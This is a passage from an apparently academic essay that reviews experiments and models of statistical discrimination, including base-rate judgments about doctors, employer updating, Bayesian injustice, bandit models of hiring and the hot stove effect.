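Cao and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In their first study, 93% of 199 participants said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and 7% said that the man was more likely. Participants then read that a stranger, "person X", had said the man was more likely. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.28, 1.2 standard deviations below the midpoint of 4. Participants thought X's statement was unfair, inaccurate and unintelligent.

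A second study, with 604 people, replaced surgery with carving up a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete. At least a third of participants now agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and they rated X only slightly below the midpoint. Base rates alone do not explain the difference, because men make up similar shares of butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may hold stronger norms of gender equality for high-status jobs.

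The third study removed some possible misunderstandings. Its 402 participants imagined a man and a woman at the same hospital, one of them a doctor and the other a nurse. They compared the chance that the man was the doctor if he had performed surgery with the chance that the woman was the doctor if she had. Again, 91% said the two chances were the same. Participants rated X at 2.49 for saying the man's chance was higher and at 6.34 for saying the chances were equal.

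Each participant also received 30 cents and could give any part of it to X. When X had made the unequal judgment, participants gave an average of 4 cents, and 65% gave nothing. When X had made the equal judgment, they gave an average of 10 cents, and 31% gave nothing. In a further experiment, participants paid their own money to punish someone who had made the unequal judgment.

In Cao and colleagues' fourth study, 896 participants gave their own prior that each member of the hospital pair was the doctor. They then learned one fact about one of the two and gave a new estimate. For 294 participants, the fact was that the man, or the woman, had performed surgery. Participants also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses do what the fact described, which let the researchers calculate the posterior implied by each person's own figures. The fifth study used the same method with 348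 people, but the job was pilot and the evidence was that the person had talked to air traffic control during a flight.

| Person and evidence | Average posterior implied by participants' own figures | Average posterior they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Man who performed surgery | 88% | 86% |
| Woman who performed surgery | 72% | 78% |
| Man who talked to air traffic control | 94% | 90% |
| Woman who talked to air traffic control | 63% | 68% |

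The reported figures are close to the implied ones and favour the man in both cases, but the gap between the man and the woman is smaller than it should be. For surgery, participants' own figures implied a gap of about 15 points, and they reported one of 8.

After some unrelated trivia questions, the people in the fifth study answered the original question about surgery and rated person X. This time 79% said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and the average rating of X was 3.29, still below the midpoint. Even the people who gave X the lowest score on every scale had put the man's chance of being the pilot about 10 points above the woman's.

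Cao and colleagues offer another explanation for what looks like hypocrisy. Either a sexist or a feminist statistician could say what X said. If participants thought sexists are more common than such statisticians, they could reasonably conclude that X was probably a sexist. They would then have judged X by a base rate, just as X had judged the woman.

The design also makes the inconsistency less stark than the paper's title suggests. Each participant learned about either the man or the woman, so the unequal posteriors come from different people's answers, and no one had to give both. Up to two fifths of those who heard about the surgery thought that only doctors perform it. For them, "equally likely" was the correct answer and X was wrong. That belief can't explain all of the 93% who chose "equally likely" in the first study, but it may explain many of them.

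### When gender should no longer matter

Gender helps us guess whether someone is a doctor only when we don't already know. In 2017, the same three researchers reported experiments, with 5,138 participants in total, that removed this uncertainty. In one, a charity invites medical professionals to an event based solely on whether they are doctors or nurses, and it is much more likely to invite doctors. More men than women will be invited, because more doctors are men. But once we know that a particular woman is a doctor, her gender doesn't help us predict whether she will be invited.

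Participants used the base rate anyway. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. They rated a female nurse's chance at 5.58 and a male nurse's at 3.70. The researchers called this "base rate intrusion" and also found it for race, nationality and age. It is the opposite of the better-known mistake of neglecting base rates. Rating the man and the woman equally would have been both accurate and fair.

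Some participants may have misread the question. Someone asked about "a female doctor who is invited" might estimate how likely an invited guest is to be a female doctor, which would confuse a likelihood with a posterior. The researchers therefore made three changes to the story. They removed the remark that more men would be invited and any mention of which jobs men and women usually do, and they described the people as distinct individuals. With all three changes, the ratings were 5.76 for a male doctor and 5.51 for a female doctor, and nearly identical for male and female nurses. Any one or two of the changes reduced the error without removing it. People can evidently ignore an irrelevant statistic when the story is worded carefully enough.

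### Stated beliefs and automatic associations

Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, compared deliberate answers, like those described so far, with automatic associations, which Gendler's argument also relies on. They told 574 volunteers that Jonathan and Elizabeth were a doctor and a nurse, without saying which was which. The volunteers marked their belief on a scale from −3 (Jonathan is definitely the doctor) to 3 (Elizabeth definitely is). They then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person can sort words when, for example, "Jonathan" and "doctor" share a response key. A negative score meant that they linked Jonathan more readily with "doctor".

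Most volunteers said that the two were equally likely to be the doctor, and the average answer was −0.30. The average test score was −0.43, a much larger effect relative to the spread of scores. Some volunteers then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. Their average answer moved toward Elizabeth, to 2.64, but their average test score was −0.20, which means that on average they still linked Jonathan with "doctor". Results were similar for a scientist and an artist, and for a man and a woman with the made-up names Lapper and Affina. When both people were men, Matthew and Benjamin, the scores ended up on the correct side of zero whichever of them was the scientist.

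Cao and Banaji conclude that implicit beliefs are relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype. Their figures also support a milder reading, that the facts moved the scores about as much when a stereotype was present as when it was absent. In the first experiment, volunteers who learned that Elizabeth was the doctor scored 0.23 higher than those who learned that Jonathan was. The corresponding differences in the other experiments were 0.24, 0.17 and, for the two men, 0.16. With a man and a woman, however, the scores started so far to one side that a shift of this size did not bring them across zero. One result fits this reading less well, because among the 81 volunteers in the first experiment whose scores had started near zero, learning that Elizabeth was the doctor had no more effect than learning where she had gone on holiday.

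A score on this test is not a credence, because someone can be certain that Elizabeth is the doctor and still be slower to sort her name with that word. Cao and Banaji say that their data do not suit a formal Bayesian analysis because they did not measure probabilities. The experiments support Gendler's claim that a stereotype can persist as an association in people who reject it, but they did not measure whether these volunteers would treat Elizabeth differently.

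How a question is asked also affects what people say they believe. Most of Cao and Banaji's volunteers called Jonathan and Elizabeth equally likely to be the doctor when the scale included that option. When Cao and colleagues asked for percentages about a similar pair, 81% of participants gave the man the higher figure. The samples differed too, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

### Employers who underrate good evidence

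The table of invented figures implies that strong evidence should almost erase a difference between groups, but only if people give the evidence its full weight. Economists call the tendency to stay too close to one's prior *conservatism*. *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* (Campos-Mercade and Mengel, 2022) tests whether employers show it.

Their first experiment, held in a laboratory, had 320 participants, a quarter of whom played employers. The rest played workers of high, medium or low ability, who if qualified were worth £20, £15 and £10 respectively to an employer who hired them. The workers belonged to two artificial groups, which the paper calls green and red, and the green workers had higher ability on average. A worker could pay to seek a qualification. High-ability workers always obtained it, medium-ability workers did so 80% of the time, and low-ability workers never did.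 Employers could see how many workers of each ability were in each group, and who had qualified, but not any individual's ability.

A qualification can reverse the ranking of the groups. Suppose there are four green workers, one of high ability and three of medium ability, and four red workers, two of high ability and two of low ability. The green workers are worth £16.25 on average and the red workers £15. Now suppose that everyone who could qualify tries to. A qualified red worker must have high ability and is worth £20. A qualified green worker probably has medium ability and is worth about £16.50 on average. An employer choosing between a qualified green worker and a qualified red worker should take the red one.

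Campos-Mercade and Mengel chose the groups so that Bayesian employers would pick the red worker in half of all such choices, but the actual employers did so 23% of the time. When the red worker was the better choice, they picked that worker only 38% of the time. Each mistake cost them an average of £1.45, or about 9% of their earnings. They did not improve over 60 rounds. The colours meant nothing outside the laboratory, so dislike of a group is an unlikely explanation.

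The workers noticed how employers were hiring, and high-ability red workers sought the qualification 73% of the time, compared with 95% for equally able green workers. Halfway through, the researchers put the employers who had hired the fewest red workers into one pool and the rest into another, then randomly assigned workers to the pools. Red workers assigned to the first pool became about 14 percentage points less likely to seek the qualification than those assigned to the second.

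A second, online experiment used real men and women. Its 515 participants judged how likely each of four candidates was to have scored in the top half on a maths and logic test. They first learned that 65% of the top performers were men, and their average prior was 52% for a male candidate and 43% for a female one. They then saw five signals about each candidate, one at a time. Each signal had a 0.7 probability of being positive if the candidate was a top performer and 0.3 if not.

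Five positive signals have a combined likelihood ratio of (7/3)^5, or about 69, which should have raised the average credence to 98.8% for men and 98.2% for women. Participants' estimates averaged about 91% and 85%, so the gap was ten times as large as it should have been. Participants updated too little for both sexes, and slightly less for men, so the gap didn't arise because they resisted good news about women in particular. When there is strong evidence in someone's favour, the same under-reaction leads to a larger underestimate if that person starts with a lower prior.

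After a positive signal, participants who never updated in the wrong direction changed their log odds by about 70% as much as they should have. Someone who underreacted to the surgery by the same proportion would treat a likelihood ratio of 5,000 as if it were about 390. Their credences would be 0.89 for the man and 0.80 for the woman, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of the 1 point a Bayesian would have.

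Participants finally chose whether to hire each candidate. Hiring cost £2.50 and paid £5 if the candidate was a top performer. Participants were 7 percentage points less likely to hire women than men. Campos-Mercade and Mengel roughly estimate that 39% of this difference came from participants' prior beliefs and correct updating, another 39% came from updating too little, and the remaining 22% may reflect a preference for hiring men.

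The first of these shares is "Bayesian" only in that it follows from the participants' priors, which had little basis. Men made up 67% of the 93 people the researchers drew their candidates from, so if 65% of the top performers were men, women were about as likely as men to be top performers. Participants who took the 65% as a sign that men did better may have confused the share of top performers who are men with the share of men who are top performers. The researchers needed unequal priors for their test, and they produced them with a true but incomplete statistic.

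### Seeing what is typical of a group

Employers in these experiments knew exactly what each signal was, but a job interview or a writing sample is open to interpretation. In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) studied whether knowing someone's group changes what an evaluator sees. Their 241 participants estimated a score between 0 and 100 for each of 75 fictitious people. Scores averaged 60 in the "orange" group and 40 in the "green" group, both with a standard deviation of 10. Participants learned each person's group, then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The person's score was the number of black dots, which participants didn't have time to count.

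As with the coin, a Bayesian's estimate is a weighted average, here of the group average and the evaluator's impression of the dots. Suppose the two get equal weight, and an orange person and a green person both seem to have 50 black dots. The Bayesian estimates are 55 for the orange person and 45 for the green person. This is textbook statistical discrimination. Now suppose the evaluator is primed to notice high scores among orange people and low scores among green people, and so sees 53 dots for the orange person and 47 for the green person. The estimates become 56.5 and 43.5. The evaluator has combined the information correctly but has, in effect, counted the group twice, once in the average and once in what they saw.

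Esponda and colleagues found this pattern and named it *representative signal distortion*. Participants overestimated members of the orange group and underestimated members of the green group, even after seeing the correct answer in each of dozens of rounds. The bias disappeared among participants who judged members of only one group, so it seems to depend on the contrast between groups. It also disappeared, with practice, among those who saw the dots before learning the group, so it seems to affect perception rather than memory or arithmetic.

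The same participants gave the group average too little weight, which on its own would have reduced discrimination, but the distortion increased it by more. Knowing the group made their estimates only slightly more accurate than those of participants who did not know it, and they could have been more accurate while discriminating less. An employer could try the same remedy by reading a work sample before learning who wrote it, though participants in this experiment saw nothing more complex than grids of dots.

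This seems to contradict the previous result, since employers had relied too much on the group and these participants relied on it too little. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022), in *Discrimination Without Reason*, an earlier version of the same work, suggest that people in both experiments put too much trust in their own impressions. In the online hiring experiment, people formed their own impression of a candidate from a profile and then received numerical signals. In the dots experiment, they received numbers about the group and formed their own impression of the individual. On this explanation, whether people overuse or underuse base rates depends on which information they had to judge for themselves.

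### Choosing how much to find out

Outside the laboratory, evaluators usually decide how much to learn about someone. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, gave 3,200 online evaluators that choice. Each judged whether five candidates had scored above a bar on a maths and science test. The candidates came from a pool of 25 men and 25 women, and evaluators knew what share of each sex had scored above it. Depending on the pool, the share was 60% for both sexes, 40% for both, or 60% for one and 40% for the other.

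Half the evaluators saw five signals about every candidate, and the other half could buy up to five at 5 cents each. A signal was positive 75% of the time for a candidate above the bar and 25% of the time for one below it. One evaluator in ten received a bonus based on one of their verdicts, $7 if it was correct and 50 cents if it was not.

Each signal cost 5 cents, and the first was worth far more than that. Without a signal, an evaluator's best guess about a candidate from a 60% group is "above the bar", which is right 60% of the time. An evaluator who buys one signal and follows it is right 75% of the time. The extra 15 points are worth 0.15 × $6.50, or about 98 cents. A Bayesian who has seen just one signal also gives the same verdict on a man and a woman with the same result, because the signal's likelihood ratio of 3 outweighs prior odds of 3 to 2 in either direction.

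A Bayesian would always buy at least three signals. Evaluators bought 2.3 on average, and in a quarter of cases they bought none. Skipping signals saved no time, because the researchers added a tedious task for each one skipped. Evaluators who could choose how many signals to buy were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% for those who saw all five. A Bayesian with five signals would be wrong about 10% of the time. The candidates most likely to suffer were those who had met the standard but belonged to a group in which most had not.

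Across all the pools, evaluators treated men and women alike, but a candidate's chances depended on how their group compared with the other one. When evaluators could choose how many signals to buy, they passed 67% of candidates from a 60% group if the other group's share was 40%, but only 61% if it was also 60%. They passed 40% of candidates from a 40% group if the other group was stronger and 46% if it was not. The other group's results are irrelevant once one knows the candidate's own, so a Bayesian would ignore them. Women in the stronger group gained as much from the contrast as men in the stronger group did.

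The evaluators whose first impressions depended most on this contrast were also the least likely to buy any signals. Among those who saw all five signals, the contrast no longer had a detectable effect on the final verdict.

### Why accuracy does not settle what is permissible

The people in these experiments departed from Bayes' rule in both directions. Those who estimated the chance that a woman who performed surgery was a doctor judged her more favorably than their own figures implied, so better reasoning would have widened the gap between her and the man. Employers who underrated five good signals were too harsh on women by their own figures, and correcting that error would have narrowed the gap. Someone who accepts unequal treatment whenever it is accurate should welcome both corrections, while someone who values equal treatment for its own sake may welcome only the second. Measuring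 how people reason can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every figure.

The hostility towards person X does not settle the question either. It shows that many people think it unfair to draw different conclusions from the same achievement, at least about doctors. But they hardly minded the same inference about butchers, and the ratings do not justify a moral principle that covers one job but not the other. X also announced the judgment to others, so participants may have objected to the announcement, or to the sort of person who would make it. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence for Basu's view that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody hears of it.

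The stakes were also small. Participants answered questions about imaginary surgeons for 21 cents, shared 30 cents with a stranger or competed for a one-in-ten chance of a $7 bonus, and no one's career depended on their choices. Cao and colleagues suspect that people would more often accept unwelcome base rates if they were paid more for accuracy. Employers might also examine each applicant more closely when a bad hire is expensive, or less closely when they have hundreds of applications to read. The experiments show what mistakes people can make, but not how often employers make them.

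A Bayesian standard for belief leaves out the moral question of whether someone should have gathered more evidence. Coffman and colleagues' evaluators could pay 5 cents for better evidence. In a pool where 60% of the men and 40% of the women had passed the bar, an evaluator who bought none and reasoned perfectly would pass every man and fail every woman. Each verdict would be the best one available on the evidence the evaluator had. A woman who had passed the bar could accept that the evaluator's credence was rational and still complain that the evaluator should have found out more.

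## An employer who knows one group less well

The evaluators who could buy signals for 5 cents had access to equally good evidence about every candidate, but many employers don't. An employer may have worked with dozens of graduates of one university and none from another, so the same reference is more informative about some applicants than others. Even if the employer knows that the two groups are equally able, it will then treat some equally able people differently, and it may never gather the evidence that would lead it to stop.

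### The same score, two estimates

Onuchic sets out the model that Phelps published in 1972. Each applicant has an ability that the employer can't see and a test score that equals this ability plus random noise. Statisticians measure the spread of such quantities by their *variance*, the square of the standard deviation. If ability and noise both follow bell curves, a Bayesian employer's estimate of ability is

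estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and noise. The noisier the score, the less weight it gets and the closer the estimate stays to the group average.

Suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 in both groups. The noise has a variance of 25 for the familiar group, so w is 0.8, and a variance of 100 for the unfamiliar group, so w is 0.5.

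| Score | Estimate for familiar group | Estimate for unfamiliar group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 66 | 60 |
| 90 | 82 | 70 |

If the employer hires everyone whose estimated ability is at least 62, an applicant from the familiar group needs a score of 65 and one from the unfamiliar group needs 74. A score of 70 is therefore enough only for the familiar applicant. Among applicants whose true ability is 70, the employer hires 84% of the familiar group and 34% of the unfamiliar group.

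The effect reverses for low scores, because the employer also gives less weight to a low score when it can't assess the applicant accurately. If it rejects only applicants whose estimated ability is below 38, it hires 66% of unfamiliar applicants whose true ability is 30, but only 16% of familiar applicants with the same ability. Noisier scores therefore hurt a group when employers are selective and help it when they hire nearly everyone.

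The economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that the employer's estimates average 50 in both groups. If the employer paid each worker exactly the estimate, average pay would be equal too, and they denied that Phelps's model described economic discrimination. A gap between the groups appears when pay or hiring does not rise in a straight line with the estimate. For example, an employer who hires only applicants with estimates above 62 takes 9% of familiar applicants and 4.5% of unfamiliar ones. Even with equal average pay, an able worker from the unfamiliar group could complain of earning 60 where a familiar worker with the same score earns 66. Weaker workers from the unfamiliar group would earn more than familiar workers with the same scores, but that does little for the able worker.

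Employers can also cause the noise by choosing how closely to read an application. Onuchic describes a model by Bartoš and colleagues (2016) in which attention takes effort and one group is better qualified on average. When most applicants are rejected, the employer reads the stronger group's applications more closely to find someone worth hiring. When most are hired, the employer reads the weaker group's more closely to find someone to reject. Both habits widen the existing gap, and the researchers' field experiments with employers and landlords fit this pattern.

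### Bayesian injustice

In *Bayesian Injustice*, Dorst and Salow (2023) call a candidate more *legible* when evaluators have better information about them. They start with two buckets of coins. Each coin has either a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads, and you expect the same mix in both buckets. You may toss each coin in bucket A once and each coin in bucket B twice, and must then bet on one coin to land heads. A coin from A that landed heads has a 2/3 chance of being weighted towards heads. A coin from B that landed heads twice has a 4/5 chance, so it is the better bet, even though you have no reason to think B contains more coins weighted towards heads.

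Their main example is a graduate department with ten places and 200 applicants, half from prestigious universities ("Presties") and half from ordinary ones ("Normies"). The department knows that the two groups are equally likely to complete the programme, but it has more experience with Presties, having taught many of them and read many letters from their professors. If a referee it knows well gives a candidate an 80% chance of finishing, its estimate should rise from 50% to nearly 80%. If an unknown referee writes the same, the estimate might rise only to 60%, because that referee could be very reliable or not reliable at all. When the noise in Normies' applications has twice the standard deviation of the noise in Presties' applications, the median class has eight Presties. A candidate whose true chance of finishing is 70% gets in 73% of the time as a Prestie and 26% of the time as a Normie.

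Dorst and Salow consider this unfair, and clearly unjust when legibility correlates with race, gender or class. They suggest that the injustice may be purely structural, with no individual to blame, like overfishing by boats that each take a reasonable catch. But they worry that this diagnosis encourages people to leave the problem to society. Alternatively, the department may have violated a *zetetic* duty, a duty about how to gather and manage evidence. To meet this duty, it could "level down" by ignoring extra information about Presties, for example by banning interviews and informal contacts, or "level up" by finding out more about Normies.

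Each remedy changes the average ability of the people hired. Suppose that half the applicants come from each group and the employer hires the 5% with the highest estimated ability. Their average ability is 66.8. If the employer levels down, making everyone's score as noisy as the unfamiliar group's, the average falls to 64.6. If it levels up, making everyone's score as accurate as the familiar group's, the average rises to 68.4, but each unfamiliar applicant must take four independent tests to match one test of a familiar applicant. The charge that the employer neglected a duty is more convincing when such tests are cheap, or when the noise comes from the employer's own careless reading. When nobody could reasonably have learned more, the structural diagnosis fits better.

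A reader of the essay objected that if Normies were equally good, departments could rise in the rankings by looking harder for the best of them. Departments don't do this, which would be some evidence that Normies are less qualified or that better information is not available. But a department that has admitted few Normies may not realize it is missing good candidates.

### Learning only from the people one hires

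*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models hiring by such employers as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and so must choose between *exploiting* the machine that looks best and *exploring* the others.

In the model, a series of firms each hire one worker. Every firm chooses among candidates from a majority group and a minority group, and sees characteristics such as their exam results. These characteristics predict skill equally well, and in the same way, in both groups. The firms don't know this and suspect that a grade or a reference might predict skill differently in each group, so they estimate its value for each group separately from shared records of past hires. Workers' skills enter the records only if they are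 hired.

Suppose test scores average 3 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2, and each point of score is worth one point of skill. The first few minority workers happen to do badly, and firms conclude that a point is worth only 0.4 for minority candidates. Firms now rate an average minority candidate at 1.2, while still judging majority candidates correctly. If that minority candidate competes with one majority candidate, the majority candidate scores below 1.2 about 18% of the time. The firm then hires the minority candidate, and its record of minority workers improves. With ten majority candidates, all of them score below 1.2 only about once in 22 million hiring rounds. Even a minority candidate with a score of 7, whom firms would rate at 2.8, would beat all ten less than once in 2,000 rounds.

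Komiyama and Noda call it *perpetual underestimation* when firms never hire from a group again after an initial sample. A lucky early sample has no such lasting effect, because firms that overestimate a group hire from it and soon see their mistake.

They measure the damage by *regret*, which is the predicted skill of the best available candidate minus that of the person hired, added up over all firms. When each firm has one applicant from each group, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, N. Four times as many firms produce about twice the regret, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. Eventually the majority candidate is weak enough that a firm hires the minority candidate, and firms learn from the result.

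If one minority candidate competes with more than log₂ N majority candidates, expected regret instead grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. Ten majority candidates are enough in a market of 1,000 firms, and twenty in a market of a million. There is then still a substantial chance of perpetual underestimation, in which firms pass over the minority candidate every time that candidate is the best. More hiring does not correct the underestimation, because it adds records only of the majority.

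Komiyama and Noda prove this result for a single characteristic. Their firms use a statistical method that pulls estimates from small samples towards zero, rather than Bayesian updating, but Komiyama and Noda expect essentially the same results with Bayesian firms. Some evidence from real workplaces also supports the result. Onuchic cites Benson and Lepage (2023), whose study of records from a large American retailer suggests that managers form biased beliefs about racial groups from their experience with earlier workers.

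### Subsidies, interviews and when to stop them

One remedy is to judge each candidate by the *upper confidence bound*, the highest skill level reasonably consistent with the data. For a group with few records, this bound is far above the estimated skill. A firm that wants the best worker today will not use it voluntarily, so Komiyama and Noda propose that the government pay the difference between the bound and the estimate as a subsidy. Regret and the total subsidy then grow only with the square root of N, even if one group is much larger. The payments never stop, but they shrink as records accumulate.

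Their "hybrid" mechanism ends the subsidy once the uncertainty about a candidate is small compared with the normal variation among candidates. After that, the variation alone gets some minority candidates hired. Regret still grows at a rate of the same order, but the total subsidy hardly grows with the size of the market.

They also analyse the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League introduced for senior jobs. The rule requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In this version of the model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something new about each. Without the rule, both finalists often come from the majority, so members of an underestimated group don't get a chance to show their ability. With the rule, a minority finalist can do well enough in the interview to overcome a low estimate.

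| Policy | Growth of expected regret | Growth of total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| None, one candidate from each group | √N | None |
| None, minority greatly outnumbered | N | None |
| Upper-confidence-bound subsidy | √N | √N |
| Hybrid subsidy | √N | Logarithmic factors only |
| Permanent Rooney Rule | N | None |

The Rooney Rule has linear regret for a different reason. When there are many majority candidates, the second-best is often better than the best minority candidate but loses the interview slot under the rule. This loss would remain even if firms knew everything about both groups. In a simulation with 1,000 firms, applying the rule to the first 100 and then dropping it produced less regret and fairer hiring.

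Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action of this kind should be temporary, but they cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues in which the benefits did not last if the policy ended before people had changed their beliefs. According to Onuchic, Fershtman and Pavan have shown that rules like this can backfire if evaluations of minority candidates are noisier, which is the problem Phelps's model describes.

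The groups in this model are equally able, so ending the underestimation is both fairer and more productive. Komiyama and Noda acknowledge that fairness and productivity would often conflict if the groups differed in ability. Their argument therefore gives an employer a reason to find out whether a group is underestimated, but does not address what the employer owes a group that turns out to be weaker on average.

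### Why bad first impressions last

The asymmetry between underestimates and overestimates is called the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that taking fewer samples after a bad start is enough to produce the effect, even if the learner doesn't stop sampling completely.

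In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 (2/12) on average, because ten new payoffs dilute it. A first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 on average, because there is just one new payoff. Since good and bad starts are equally likely, the learner's final average is expected to be −0.14, below the true average of 0.

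A Bayesian takes account of how small a sample is, but whether this prevents bias depends on what counts as bias. In one example, many employers each assess a different group. They start with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), for the share of good workers in the group, and this prior is correct because the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each employer hires one worker, then hires two more from the group if that worker is good and never hires from it again if the worker is bad.

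| Workers hired | Share of employers | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One bad | 6/12 | 0.33 |
| One good, then two bad | 1/12 | 0.40 |
| Two good and one bad, the first good | 2/12 | 0.60 |
| Three good | 3/12 | 0.80 |

The final estimates average exactly 0.50, the true average. But seven in twelve employers (58%) end up with an estimate below 0.50, although only half the groups are really below it. The pessimists outnumber the optimists, but their estimates are less extreme because they have seen less.

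Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average, however their early beliefs affect how much they sample. But if payoffs and priors follow bell curves and learners sample more after a good start, most of them end up with beliefs below the true average. When learners make two observations, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad one, 53.4% end up below the true average if the noise in each payoff has the same variance as what they are studying, and 57.7% do if the noise has five times that variance.

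None of these employers can correct the bias by learning about it. An employer who has seen one bad worker and then stopped hiring from the group should have an estimate of 0.33, and statistics about other employers do not change that. For job seekers, however, the average belief may matter less than the number of employers willing to hire them. Employers who think too highly of a group make up for those who have stopped hiring from it only if they have enough jobs for everyone.

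### What an employer gains by exploring

Suppose an employer knows that 60% of workers from a familiar group are good, and has a Beta(1, 1) prior for the share of good workers in an unfamiliar group. Its estimate for the unfamiliar group is 50%, so if it has only one job to fill, it should hire a familiar worker. An employer who expects to hire again has a reason to act differently.

If it has ten jobs to fill one after another, hiring only familiar workers gives it six good ones on average. It could instead try one unfamiliar worker. Half the time that worker is good, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the employer fills the other nine jobs from the unfamiliar group. Half the time the worker is bad, and it returns to the familiar group. The expected number of good workers is

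0.5 + ½ × 9 × 2/3 + ½ × 9 × 0.6 = 6.2

Trying the unfamiliar group is therefore the better plan, even though its members look worse. The two plans do equally well with four jobs, and trying the unfamiliar group does better with any larger number. This advantage exists only because the employer knows so little about the group. With a prior of Beta(10, 10), the estimate would still be 0.50, but one good worker would raise it only to 0.52, and the employer would have no reason to change its hiring.

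A learner that cares about future information therefore has a reason to give the less familiar group more chances than its current estimates alone would justify, even if it doesn't care about fairness and doesn't distort its credences. In Komiyama and Noda's model, each firm hires only once, so the benefit of its experiment goes to later firms. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for this reason. They also cite Bergman, Li and Raymond (2020), who used upper confidence bounds to choose which job applicants to interview and improved both the quality and the diversity of those selected.

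How much exploration helps depends on the kind of news the work produces. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm can employ one of two workers, A and B, and thinks A is very slightly more likely to be good. In research, the news is mostly good, such as a major discovery. If A makes no discovery for a while, the firm becomes less confident in A and soon tries B. For an airline pilot, the news is mostly bad, such as an emergency landing. As long as A has no accidents, the firm grows more confident in A, and B may never fly. A tiny difference in the firm's initial beliefs then produces very different careers, even though the firm plans ahead and makes the best use of the information it can get.

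Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) reach a similar conclusion about groups in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. People who have a rewarding enough early encounter with one group may stop investigating others that are just as good or better. An earlier version, *Inaccurate Stereotypes from Rational Exploration*, found inaccurate stereotypes even among simulated learners that used Thompson sampling, a method in which the learner's chance of choosing an option equals the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Two online experiments with 2,404 participants in total replicated the result.

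A self-interested employer stops trying workers from the unfamiliar group when another trial is no longer in their interest, which may be well before the group has had what its members would regard as a fair chance. The employer with ten jobs gives up on the group after one bad worker, although there is still a 16% chance that more than 60% of the group are good.

### Inferring guilt from how often people are checked

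Employers can also form beliefs by watching other people's decisions. In *Naive Utility Calculus underlies the reproduction of disparities in social groups*, Meng and Xu (2021) tested this with a fictional border patrol. Visitors from various planets come to buy gems, and some try to leave without paying. An officer named Alex knows each planet's theft rate and scans visitors only when necessary, because scanning is expensive. Participants saw how many visitors Alex scanned out of six from the same planet. They then estimated that planet's theft rate and decided whether to scan the next visitor from there.

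If a scan costs c and catching a thief is worth r, scanning is worthwhile only when the theft rate is above c/r. Someone who sees Alex scan nearly everyone from a planet can therefore infer that the planet's theft rate is high. The 46 participants who saw only the number of scans reasoned this way, and the more visitors Alex had scanned, the more likely they were to scan the next one. They had no earlier stereotypes about these planets.

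Another 36 participants also saw how many of the scanned visitors were thieves. They too followed Alex overall, but not on the six planets where the results contradicted the scanning, such as one where Alex scanned all six visitors and caught nobody. They tended to estimate a moderate theft rate for such planets. With so few people and planets, the experiment could have missed a remaining tendency to copy Alex, but it supports Meng and Xu's advice to publish both the number of police searches and their results.

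Suppose that officers search 600 people from one group and 100 from another, and find contraband on 60 and 10 of them. An observer who hears only about the searches, or only about the 60 and the 10, may conclude that the first group is far more criminal. The hit rate is 10% in both. (It matches the rate in the whole group only if officers choose whom to search at random within each group.)

The participants' inference was reasonable because they had good grounds to trust Alex. A real officer may have learned whom to search from other officers, who learned it from records of earlier searches. An observer who treats each officer's choices as independent evidence would then count the same few cases many times. Meng and Xu stress that it is often wrong to assume an officer is knowledgeable and well-meaning.

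### Beliefs that survive counterexamples

Many beliefs about groups are expressed as *generics*, sentences such as "ducks lay eggs" or "women are less intelligent than men" that attribute a trait to a group without specifying how many of its members have it. Most ducks don't lay eggs, since half are male and some females are infertile, but "ducks lay eggs" is still true. Someone with a prejudice can use this feature of generics to dismiss every counterexample. Solomon, for example, grew up believing that women are less intelligent than men. If a generic allows for so many exceptions, why should meeting intelligent women give him any reason to stop believing it?

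Silva answers by linking the generic to claims about chances. Suppose Solomon considers five hypotheses, on which the chance that the next intelligent person he meets is a man is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. His credences in them are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so his confidence that the chance favours men is 0.95. On a bus, he overhears a highly intelligent conversation and sees that the speaker is a woman. By Bayes' rule, his confidence falls to 0.89. If he then meets equal numbers of intelligent men and women in ordinary places, it falls to about 0.49 after 42 people and below 0.1 after 152.

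The generic "men are more intelligent than women" does not mean the same as any claim about chances, but Silva gives two reasons why Solomon must give it up too. Solomon believed it because he took the people in his home town to be representative, and he can't keep assuming this while thinking that intelligent people are probably women as often as men. It would also be very odd to say that men are not likely to be more intelligent than women, but that they are more intelligent. Evidence about chances can therefore defeat a generic that compares two groups, though it does not defeat the one about ducks.

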